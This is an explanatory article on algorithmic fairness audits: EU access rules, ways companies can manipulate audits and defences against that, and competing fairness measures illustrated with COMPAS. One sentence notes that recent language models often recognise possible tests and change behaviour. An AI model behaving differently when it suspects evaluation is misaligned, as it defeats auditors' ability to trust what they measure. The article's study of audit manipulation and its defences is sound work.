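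The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors much more access, but its strongest rules cover only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, not a bank's credit model or a city's welfare model. The covered companies must pay for a yearly independent audit and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

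The EU's AI Act classes such models as "high-risk", along with many tools for hiring and policing. It lets supervisory authorities see the documentation and the data used for training and testing, but they can demand source code only when they need it to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for these uses until December 2027 at the latest. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, directly.

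The high-risk rules give journalists and independent researchers no comparable right of access. A rejected borrower can ask the bank to explain the system's role in the decision, but can't demand the other applicants' records needed to show a gap between groups.

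## Audits that the audited company can influence

An auditor with a legal right to test a model still depends on the company that runs it. The company usually knows about the audit and supplies the answers, data or explanation that the auditor evaluates. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out that regulators currently have to announce their audits in advance.

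Even with unlimited queries, an auditor learns nothing about how a company treats ordinary customers if the company gives the auditor different answers. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, compare this danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker built vehicles that detected emissions tests and met the limits only during them.

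The difference between a system's behaviour in tests and in normal use may be unintentional. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook in which the recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during the research. A language model may also change its behaviour without instruction from the company, since recent models often identify a situation as a possible test.

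### Meta's ad library

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, runs a public, searchable library of the ads on its platforms. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it to look for investment scams and fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, which would cost it revenue. In December 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described the company's response, using internal documents. His report is reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

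Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam ads. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. Their stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Eventually they went four days without finding any. A prominent Japanese legislator said that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" that it has used in the United States, Europe, India and elsewhere.

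Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading. Meta had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and he argued that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platforms. But after staff cleaned up the results for the regulators' favourite search terms, those results were no longer a fair sample of the ads users saw. Stone also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year, which is better evidence of a real decline, although the figure is Meta's own.

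The regulators were checking ads, not a model's decisions about people, and the report doesn't accuse Meta of giving them false data. Meta could influence what they found because it knew what they would search for. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by doing too little against scam ads. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), the Commission found millions of deceptive ads, which users in the EU had seen billions of times. Meta rejects the findings.

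### How few answers a company has to change

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers a company would have to falsify to pass a fairness audit. The auditor measures the gap d between two groups' selection rates, and the company passes if the gap is no larger than a limit ε. If its true gap is too large, it has to change at least this many answers, rounded up:

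m = (|d| − ε) × n_min

Here n_min is the number of audited cases from the smaller group. A balanced audit of 400 queries has 200 cases from each group, so changing one answer moves a group's selection rate by half a percentage point. Changing two answers can therefore hide a gap one point over the limit. If the smaller group supplies only 40 of the 400 cases, changing one answer moves its rate by 2.5 points, which is enough to hide the same gap.

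A one-point gap is small, and an audit of this size couldn't measure it reliably because of sampling error. Hiding ten points takes 20 false answers, which is still only 5% of the total.

The auditor can try to catch false answers by including k check questions to which they already know the model's usual answer, for example because someone has asked the same thing as an ordinary customer. If the company changes m of n answers, the chance that it changes at least one check question is about:

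1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

q is the chance that the company can't tell a check question from the others. Each check question exposes the company with probability qm/n, and the formula subtracts from 1 the chance that none of the k check questions does. With two changed answers out of 400, 20 check questions and q = 1, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. The table gives this chance for larger gaps and other numbers of check questions, again with q = 1.

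| Gap hidden | Answers changed | 5 check questions | 20 check questions | 50 check questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 2.5% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 5 points | 10 | 12% | 40% | 72% |
| 10 points | 20 | 23% | 64% | 92% |

To have a 95% chance of catching just two false answers, the auditor would need to know the right answer to more than 300 of the 400 questions, and would then have little need to ask the company. If human labellers supplied the known answers, a mismatch may only mean that the model got the answer wrong, not that the company falsified it.

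### Replacing the model afterwards

A company could also answer every question honestly and then switch to another model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage this could do. In their setup, the auditor has recorded the model's decisions on B people. The new model has to repeat those decisions but can treat everyone else differently. Whichever B people the auditor chooses, the company can widen the gap by at least:

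(N − B) ÷ s_max

N is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if the company reversed them, and s_max is the size of the larger group. Suppose there are two groups of 500 people, the model selects 60% of one and 50% of the other, and the auditor checks 100 people.

1. In the favoured group, the model rejects 200 people. Selecting any of them would widen the gap.
2. In the other group, it selects 250 people. Rejecting any of them would also widen the gap.
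3. N is therefore 450. If all 100 people the auditor checked are among these 450, the company can still reverse 350 decisions.
4. Each reversal widens the gap by 1/500, or 0.2 percentage points. The gap can grow by 70 points, from 10 to 80.

This auditor made the best possible choice of whom to check. With a random sample of 100, which would include about 45 of the 450 people, the gap could grow by about 81 points. Limiting the growth to five points would require checking 425 of the 1,000 people, even with the best choice. Verma and colleagues also consider audits in which the sample has to reflect the model's true gap. This requirement makes the worst case larger, because the auditor has to check some people whose decisions the company has no reason to reverse.

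The formula overstates what a typical model could do, because it lets the company choose each person's decision separately. A model applies one rule to everyone, so if it has to keep the same decisions for 100 audited people, it will tend to treat similar people as before. Verma and colleagues tested this with logistic regression and small neural networks, using data on students, borrowers and criminal defendants. They searched for the most biased model that still gave the audited people the same decisions. The gap grew much less than the formula allows. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, it grew very little once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people.

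The worst case still matters if a company overrides its model's decisions in selected cases. It can do this without retraining the model, and Godinot and colleagues consider it realistic. But a lender that reversed hundreds of decisions would probably lose good customers, and someone who kept monitoring selection rates would notice an 80-point gap. The calculation covers a single audit, and Verma and colleagues suggest that repeated audits and monitoring the model while it is in use could limit such changes.

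### Data and explanations from the company

Some auditors work from a sample of records that the company provides. Lafargue and colleagues show that a company can select a sample that looks fair and resembles its full data closely enough to pass some statistical tests. Only an authority with access to the full dataset can check the sample properly, and that authority could measure fairness on all the records instead. An auditor without such access is safer drawing its own sample than accepting the company's, although this doesn't help if the company has left records out of the data.

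A company that controls how its model is explained can also present the most flattering explanation, because more than one set of reasons can fit the same decisions. The lender's use of credit history, for example, looked like a rule about age. Companies often explain a complicated model with a separate tool that infers reasons from the model's answers. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes research in which such tools gave innocent explanations for a model that discriminated.

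Publishing the model's predictions doesn't solve this. The survey cites a proof that explanations can still mislead an auditor who relies on them instead of inspecting the model. But an explanation can be useful as a claim to test. For example, if a bank says that postcode plays no part in its decisions, a black-box audit can check this.

### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues propose an audit in which the company doesn't know which of its answers count:

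1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of cases that represents the people the model makes decisions about.
2. The company records its model's answer to every case. It sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the list, which doesn't reveal the answers but lets the auditor detect any later change to them.
3. The auditor picks a smaller random sample of cases and reads those answers through *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method that hides from the company which entries someone has looked up.

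A company that wants to cheat now has to falsify answers across the whole list. The method works with any type of model and shows the auditor no more answers than an ordinary audit would, which helps to protect trade secrets. Looking up an answer is also fast, taking about a thousandth of a second in the smallest database tested and under four seconds in the largest. But a regulator would need the power to make companies take part and answer the extra cases.

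The researchers calculated what would happen if a company tried to hide half of its model's gap between groups. For a model trained on the COMPAS data, which had a 16-point gap by race, the company would change 39 of 1,389 answers if it knew the questions, and 156 of 2,778 if it didn't. With 20 check questions, the chance of catching the company rose from 37% to 60%. The method helped much less with a model that detected hateful posts, where the gap between language groups was under one point and the smaller group made up 8% of the cases. Even with 50 check questions, the chance of catching the company rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

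These gains depend on how cautious the company is. In all seven of the researchers' tests, the number of changes under the new method matches the number a company would make if it removed its entire gap from the list to be safe, rather than the half it would otherwise have removed. A company that accepted a greater risk of failing would change fewer answers, and the auditor would be less likely to catch it.

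The method also can't prove that the recorded answers are the ones ordinary customers get, which only the check questions test. Godinot and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which the company runs its model on encrypted questions it can't read. This version needs no agreed list, but it takes far more computing and often requires changes to the model.

Auditors can also hide an audit by sending queries that look like ordinary use. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, 2026) note that one auditor rarely has enough realistic cases for this. They propose that several organisations, such as hospitals or employers, each query the model with their own private records and share only the totals for each group.

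A participant who secretly works for the company can undermine this plan by reporting false totals. In one simulation, 20 honest auditors tested a language model that judged whether online comments were toxic. Its rates for comments about Christians and about Muslims differed by 23 percentage points, but adding two dishonest auditors made the model look fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore spread the audit over several rounds and give less weight to anyone whose reports are inconsistent from one round to the next. With this defence, no moderately or very unfair model passed in their tests, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the limit were harder to judge correctly. The defence assumes that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate and that the company can't recognise the queries.

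### Knowledge the company doesn't have

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that auditors collect their own cases with known correct answers. For a social network's moderation model, these could include posts that any reasonable filter should allow. If the company's answers are wrong more often than a competent model's would be, the auditor has reason to suspect manipulation.

The auditor has to keep these cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company can always pass if it knows which sets of answers the auditor would find believable. At least one of those sets must also be fair, because otherwise the auditor could call the company unfair without an audit. The company can submit that set. A public dataset is therefore a poor choice for this check.

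The auditor also has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. Even an honest company's model makes mistakes, so a strict limit will lead to false accusations, while a loose one gives a dishonest company room to change answers. For some decisions, such as a bank's rejection of a loan applicant, the correct answers are hard to get.

### Proofs and inspection

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. Godinot and colleagues describe one system that proves a company trained its decision trees fairly, and another that certifies fairness on the data a model receives in use. The company has to cooperate, and the proof can require a lot of computation. It covers only the measure, model and data named in it. If the data record people's ethnicity wrongly, for example, a valid proof can certify a gap between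 ethnic groups that is smaller than the real one.

Alternatively, the company can run the model on secure hardware, a protected processor designed to stop the company from tampering with the audit. The auditor then has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

An auditor can also inspect the model's internal signals, which were decisive for detecting false answers in experiments by Goyal and colleagues. Signals from layers near the input helped most. In a real audit, the company could supply false signals too, unless the auditor ran the model independently.

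Even then, the auditor needs to confirm that the company has handed over the model it uses. One way is to run past applications through the model and compare the results with the decision letters that applicants received. The company has to keep dated copies of every version for this to work, because otherwise a mismatch may only mean that it has updated the model since then.

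## What each fairness measure demands

An auditor who gets honest answers from a company still has to decide which rates to compare between groups. In 2016 two sides compared different rates for the COMPAS risk score and reached opposite conclusions about whether it was biased.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It then searched public records to see who had a new arrest within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more (medium or high risk) as a flag. Its counts give these rates:

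| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Negative predictive value | 65.0% | 71.2% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged 44.9% of the Black defendants and 23.5% of the white ones. Among those with a new arrest, it failed to flag a larger share of the white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. The relative gap in false positive rates was larger when only high scores counted as flags, with a rate three times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

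Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that error rates were the wrong test and that the same rating meant about the same risk in both groups. Of the people COMPAS flagged, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants were arrested again. Anthony Flores and colleagues also found that Black and white defendants with the same individual score reoffended at about the same rate, according to Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021).

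Both sides' arithmetic was correct, but they measured different things. ProPublica grouped people by whether they later reoffended and looked at how COMPAS had rated them, while ProPublica's critics looked at how often people with the same rating reoffended. Both relied on arrest records, so uneven policing could distort either set of figures.

American psychologists had a similar argument about educational tests in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1968 Anne Cleary called a test biased if it consistently predicted grades that were too high or too low for one group, which is close to Northpointe's standard. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed instead that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of admission in every group, which is closer to ProPublica's. The psychologists found that such definitions conflicted, and they never agreed on one.

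In the formulas below, P is a probability, or the share of people it describes, and a vertical bar means "among". Ŷ = 1 means the tool flags a person, Y = 1 means the person has the outcome, S is the person's score, and A and B are the two groups.

### Equal selection rates

The simplest measure, also known as demographic parity or independence, asks a tool to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B)

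In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people, the tool fails because it flags 50% of group A and 32% of group B.

The moral case for this measure is clearest when a flag brings a benefit, such as a job interview. If two groups are equally able, or differ only because one had worse schools, an employer may owe it to them to interview the same share of each. The measure also doesn't rely on labels, so biased records of past performance can't distort it.

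US discrimination law uses a related comparison in the four-fifths rule, but a gap alone doesn't make a practice illegal. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of the Duke Power Company, which required a high school diploma for promotion and so excluded most of its Black workers. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1971 because the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. If the company had shown that the job required a diploma, the same gap would have been legal.

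The usual objection is that a perfect tool fails this test whenever base rates differ. In the two-group example, a tool that made no mistakes would flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B. To flag both groups at the same rate, it would have to flag some people without the outcome or miss some people with it.

A tool can also pass while treating one group carelessly. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for jobs, and 50 in each group could do the work. The employer interviews everyone in group A and hires the 50 capable ones, then hires 50 people from group B at random. The selection rates are equal, but every capable applicant in group A gets a job, while those in group B have a 50% chance. About half of the people hired from group B will also struggle, and a model trained on their records may learn to rate applicants from that group lower.

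de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives a more extreme case, in which a tool judges everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other incorrectly. If half of each group is qualified, it still selects half of each.

Biases inside a model can also cancel out. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model that favours a group through one feature and penalises it through another, so the group is selected at the same rate as everyone else. Ferrara tests for this by checking whether a second model can guess people's group from how much each feature contributed to each decision. If its guesses beat chance, the first model is treating the groups differently.

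### Equal error rates

ProPublica's standard, also known as equalized odds or separation, compares people who have the same outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 1 and y = 0

With y = 1 the formula compares true positive rates, and with y = 0 it compares false positive rates. The tool in the two-group example passes because both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. A weaker version called equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. For a tool that produces scores, the average score among people with the outcome must be the same in each group, and so must the average among people without it.

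The measure is meant to ensure that people who behave the same way face the same risk of a mistake. A defendant who would commit no crime if released has a complaint if belonging to one group doubles the chance of being jailed. The seriousness of that complaint depends on what happens to people who are flagged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that a high false positive rate seems unfair to Black defendants if a flag leads to prison, but not if it leads to helpful services. The same mistake can also harm some people more than others, as when a court sets bail too high for someone who is poor.

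A group's false positive rate can change without any change in how the tool treats anyone. In the two-group example, the tool wrongly flags 160 of the 800 people in group B without the outcome, or 20%. Suppose 800 more people without the outcome join group B, all so clearly low-risk that the tool flags none of them. The false positive rate falls to 10% (160 of 1,600), but the original members are no better off.

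Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how this could happen in a court. If prosecutors start charging Black people with minor drug offences, many low-risk defendants enter the system and judges release them. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls because the number of harmless defendants rises while the number wrongly detained stays the same. The court looks fairer by this measure, even though the change arguably hurt Black people.

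The same arithmetic can hide harsher treatment. After the 800 newcomers arrive, the tool could wrongly flag another 160 of group B's original members. Its false positive rate would return to 20% (320 of 1,600 people), and its true positive rate would stay at 80%. The tool would satisfy equal error rates exactly, even though it would wrongly flag 40% of the original harmless members instead of 20%.

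Error rates can also differ between groups when everyone faces the same standard. In another of de Raaij's examples, a bank lends to anyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying. Applicants' chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100% in one group and from 50% to 100% in the other. Even if the bank knows every applicant's exact chance, it turns away 56% of the people in the first group who would have repaid, and 42% in the second.

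Corbett-Davies and Goel take this as a general reason to distrust comparisons of error rates. To tell whether a bank discriminates, they would check whether it holds people close to the cut-off to the same standard in both groups. Error rates also depend on how many people are far from the cut-off, which varies between groups for reasons that may have nothing to do with the bank.

### Calibration within groups

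Flores and colleagues' standard asks that a given score mean the same chance of the outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) = s, for every score s

If a tool gives 100 people in each group a score of 0.7, about 70 in each should have the outcome. A weaker version requires only that each score mean the same chance in both groups, so a score of 0.7 could mean a 60% chance in both. Even a tool that gives higher scores to people less likely to have the outcome can pass the weaker version, if it does so in the same way in both groups.

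The tool in the two-group example only flags people or doesn't, but each of these answers can be read as a score. A flag means an 80% chance of the outcome in group A and a 50% chance in group B. No flag means a 20% chance in group A and a 6% chance in group B. Neither answer means the same chance in both groups, so the tool fails this measure.

The moral reason is that a judge who applies one threshold to everyone needs a score to mean the same thing whoever has it. If a 7 meant a 70% risk for one group and 50% for another, the judge would have a reason to consider a defendant's race when interpreting the 7. COMPAS had this problem with sex. In ProPublica's data, an estimated 61% of men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women.

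A calibrated score can still discriminate by leaving out information. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with more than a 15% chance of default. In each of two groups, 500 applicants have a 5% chance and 500 have a 35% chance.

1. In group A the bank looks at income and credit history, gives each applicant the right score and lends to the 500 safe ones.
2. In group B it ignores this information and gives all 1,000 applicants the group's average, 20%.
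3. The scores are calibrated in both groups. In group B, exactly 20% of the people with a score of 20% would default.
4. The bank refuses everyone in group B, including 500 people as safe as those it accepted in group A.

Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the bank could score everyone by postcode alone, without knowing who belongs to which group. The scores are calibrated if Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, but the bank can still refuse nearly all Black applicants if most of them live in postcodes with high default rates. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. The bank also loses good customers this way, but a careless builder could produce the same result by leaving out useful features.

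Rounding scores into categories creates another loophole. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a tool that reports only low, medium or high risk can set a lower cut-off for "high" in one group and still have about the same share of reoffenders in each category across groups. Calibration is therefore weak evidence of fair treatment unless the auditor also knows what information the tool used and where it set its cut-offs.

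### Individual fairness

All three measures so far compare averages, which may be no comfort to someone whom a tool treats worse than a nearly identical person. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed comparing individuals instead. In de Raaij's notation, the condition for any two people x and y is:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) describes how the tool treats person x. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the chance of a flag, and D is the difference between two people's chances. The *similarity metric* d measures how different the two people are in ways that matter for the decision. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart by this metric, their chances of approval can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

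The table of errors for the two-group example can't show whether the tool passes, because it doesn't include how similar any two people are. But a tool with a strict threshold will normally fail. Two people with scores just above and just below the threshold may be almost identical, yet one is certain to be flagged and the other is certain not to be. To pass, the tool would have to make some decisions near the threshold by lottery.

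Treating everyone identically always satisfies the condition, so a bank that refused every applicant would pass. De Raaij therefore describes the goal as finding the most accurate tool that meets the condition.

The harder problem is choosing d. If the metric puts every member of group A at a distance of 1 from every member of group B, the measure allows the tool to flag everyone in A and nobody in B. A more reasonable metric can have a similar effect. One based on arrest records would treat two people who committed the same offences as different if the police arrested only one of them.

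De Raaij suggests asking randomly chosen people how similar they find pairs of individuals, then training a model to reproduce their answers. That would make the choice of similarity metric less arbitrary, but the metric could also pick up the respondents' prejudices. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, individual fairness "displaces the question to the choice of d", where d is the similarity metric.

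Two related measures work without a metric. One, *envy-freeness*, requires that nobody would prefer another person's chances to their own. De Raaij thinks it could work for online ads, because people want to see different ones. It doesn't work for loans, because nearly everyone wants approval, so the bank would have to give all applicants the same chance.

*Counterfactual fairness*, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. Testing this depends on assumptions about cause and effect. For example, if caste affects how much education people get, a loan applicant might have had a different education had they belonged to another caste, and a lender that rewards education may be passing on the disadvantage.

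### Hedden's coins

Hedden argues that most statistical measures are not requirements of fairness at all. Hedden considers eleven, including equal selection rates, both error rates, precision and calibration within groups, but not individual fairness. The argument depends on an imaginary case:

1. Each person receives a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each has a label with its true chance of landing heads.
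2. Everyone then goes at random to room A or room B.
3. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict. Each room then has 10 heads among its 20 people, so the base rates are equal. The other measures are not:

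| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
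| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to fair and harder to predict. Hedden's argument can be set out as follows:

1. If fairness requires a measure, every fair algorithm satisfies it.
2. The coin algorithm is perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms, uses only the relevant fact about each person, and no other algorithm could predict better.
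3. The coin algorithm violates ten of the eleven measures.
4. So fairness doesn't require any of those ten.

Calibration within groups is the only measure left, because a score that equals the coin's true chance is always calibrated. Hedden defends the further claim that fairness requires calibration, which the example doesn't show, only briefly and with some caution. He argues that if a score meant different risks for different groups, anyone relying on it would be treating people differently because of their group. He also accepts that a calibrated algorithm can be unfair in other ways.

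The conclusion also holds for loans instead of coins. If researchers used a calibrated score to predict loan default and randomly assigned the borrowers to two rooms, the score's error rates could differ between the rooms by chance. Nobody would say that the score was unfair to anyone because of their room, even if past injustice had made some of the borrowers poor.

### Are people like coins?

Critics have questioned whether a case about rooms can settle what fairness requires for race or sex. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises one reply by Eleonora Viganò and colleagues. They argue that a coin's label describes that coin, whereas a defendant's score is based on how other people with similar records behaved. Two people with the same record may have very different chances of reoffending, so a defendant has a reason to object to the score that a person with a labelled coin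 doesn't have.

Hedden agrees that rooms differ from races, which have a history of oppression and affect people's lives, but replies that one fair algorithm that violates a measure is enough to show that fairness doesn't always require that measure. This is a good answer to the claim that fairness requires equal error rates for all groups, but it doesn't refute the more limited claim that fairness requires them for groups with a history of mistreatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a view of this kind from Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, who think a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its builders could improve it for that group without unreasonably reducing its accuracy for others.

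Another reply counts only misjudging a person's chances as an error. If someone's 0.6 coin lands tails, predicting heads was still right, because the coin had a 60% chance of heads. The algorithm makes no errors in either room by this definition, so it satisfies equal error rates. But this version of the measure is hard to use in practice, because real defendants have no labels showing their chances, and an auditor can see only what they later did.

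### Does calibration deserve its special place?

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) disputes Hedden's support for calibration. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them but not others. In Hu's example, people with a score of 8 have an 80% chance of the outcome whether they are Black or white, and whether aged 20 or 35, but the chance is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women.

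Emily, who is white, female and 20, scores an 8. She has an 80% chance when grouped with white people or with 20-year-olds, 67.5% when grouped with women, and 70% when grouped with white 20-year-old women. Philosophers call this dependence on the choice of group the *reference class problem*. Calibration by race doesn't solve it, so a judge still can't be sure that Emily's 8 means the same as another defendant's.

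Calibrating the score for more groups helps but can't remove the problem, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Any other tool misjudges the risk of some people, and those people form a group for which its scores are miscalibrated. Hu's objection is strongest against the claim that calibration guarantees equal treatment of individuals. Checking calibration by race can still reveal that a tool overestimates the risk of Black defendants as a whole, and Hu leaves open whether there are other reasons to want calibration.

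Benjamin Eva doubts that fairness requires calibration even for important groups. In a case that Hu discusses, a score of 5% corresponds to a true risk of 3.75% for young drivers and 2.5% for old ones, so it overstates risk more for old drivers. At a score of 10%, the error favours old drivers by enough to offset this, and Eva concludes that the tool is fair to both age groups. Hu replies that the offset doesn't help an old driver with a low score, who is still worse off than a young driver with the same score.

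In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen adds that people don't normally regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently.

### Hellman's defence of error rates

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends error rates as a measure of fairness but doesn't strictly require them to be equal. Calibration helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but fairness also depends on what the court does to people. A court that jails people based on a score has to decide how many harmless people it is willing to jail to keep one dangerous person from going free. Hellman argues that it should make this trade-off the same way for every group.

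The ratio of false positives to false negatives is therefore worth checking. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants and missed 532, about three wrong flags for every two misses. It wrongly flagged 349 white defendants and missed 461, about three wrong flags for every four misses. We would expect this pattern if the tool's designers cared less about wrongly flagging Black defendants than white defendants.

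Hellman regards such a difference as a sign of possible unfairness, not proof, because the ratio also depends on base rates. In the two-group example, the tool has the same error rates in both groups, but it makes 100 wrong flags and 100 misses in group A, and 160 wrong flags and 40 misses in group B. Hedden's coin example doesn't refute this position, since Hedden also accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness.

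For COMPAS, a single threshold could explain at least part of the difference. Black defendants in Broward County had a higher rate of new arrests and tended to have higher scores. When more of a group scores above the threshold, a tool tends to wrongly flag more people in that group and miss fewer who reoffend, even if every score is accurate. To tell whether the designers weighed the mistakes unequally, an investigator would need to know how they chose the threshold and whether arrests measure reoffending equally well in both groups.

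## Why the measures conflict

ProPublica wanted COMPAS to have the same error rates for Black and white defendants, and Northpointe wanted a flag to mean the same risk in both groups. No realistic tool could have done both exactly, because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones were arrested again. The conflict follows mathematically whenever base rates differ, so better engineering can't remove it.

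### Precision against error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the COMPAS dispute with a formula that follows from the table of errors. For a group of N people with base rate p:

1. The tool correctly flags true positive rate × pN people.
2. It wrongly flags false positive rate × (1 − p)N people.
3. The number of wrong flags for each correct one is (1 − precision)/precision. At a precision of 80%, this is 20/80, or 0.25.
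4. Dividing the second quantity by the first must give the third. Rearranging:

false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × true positive rate

In the two-group example, the first factor, the odds of the outcome, is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. Because the odds differ, if the groups have the same error rates, their precision must differ, and if they have the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ.

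| | Odds of the outcome | Precision | Wrong flags per correct flag | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 80% | 0.25 | 80% | 20% |
| Group B, same error rates as A | 0.25 | 50% | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Group B, same precision as A | 0.25 | 80% | 0.25 | 80% | 5% |

No true positive rate would give the tool both a precision of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in group B. With 160 wrong flags, it would need 640 correct ones, but only 200 people in the group have the outcome.

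A tool that never flags anyone wrongly is an exception. Its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so it only has to catch the same share of people with the outcome in each group. But the groups still differ among the people it doesn't flag. If it catches 80% of people with the outcome, an unflagged person has a 17% chance of the outcome in group A and a 5% chance in group B.

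Under the formula, if COMPAS had equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, against 52% of the white defendants who did. Chouldechova found a gap in error rates at every cut-off, including the higher one that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

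Such a gap can lead to unequal punishment. If a court added a year to the sentence of everyone COMPAS flagged, then among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants would serve 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants.

Equal precision makes some gap in error rates unavoidable, but the size of that gap can vary. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes how to find the tool with the smallest gap among those whose flags are equally likely to be correct in every group. That tool was often nearly as accurate as the most accurate tool with equal precision.

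### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three only if the features predict everyone's outcome perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem applies to scores from both computers and human judges. It holds even if the scorer knows the true chance of the outcome for every combination of features, knows each person's group, and can randomly give different scores to people with the same features.

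The proof is short:

1. If 100 people in a group have a calibrated score of 0.7, their scores add up to 70, which is also the number of them with the outcome. Adding over all scores, a group's total score equals the number of its members with the outcome.
2. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. The other two conditions make x and y the same in both groups.
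3. For a group with base rate p, the average score is therefore (1 − p)x + py, and by the first step this equals p. Rearranging gives x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).
4. In the two-group example, this means x = 1 − y for group A and x = 0.25 × (1 − y) for group B. Both can be true only if y = 1 and x = 0.
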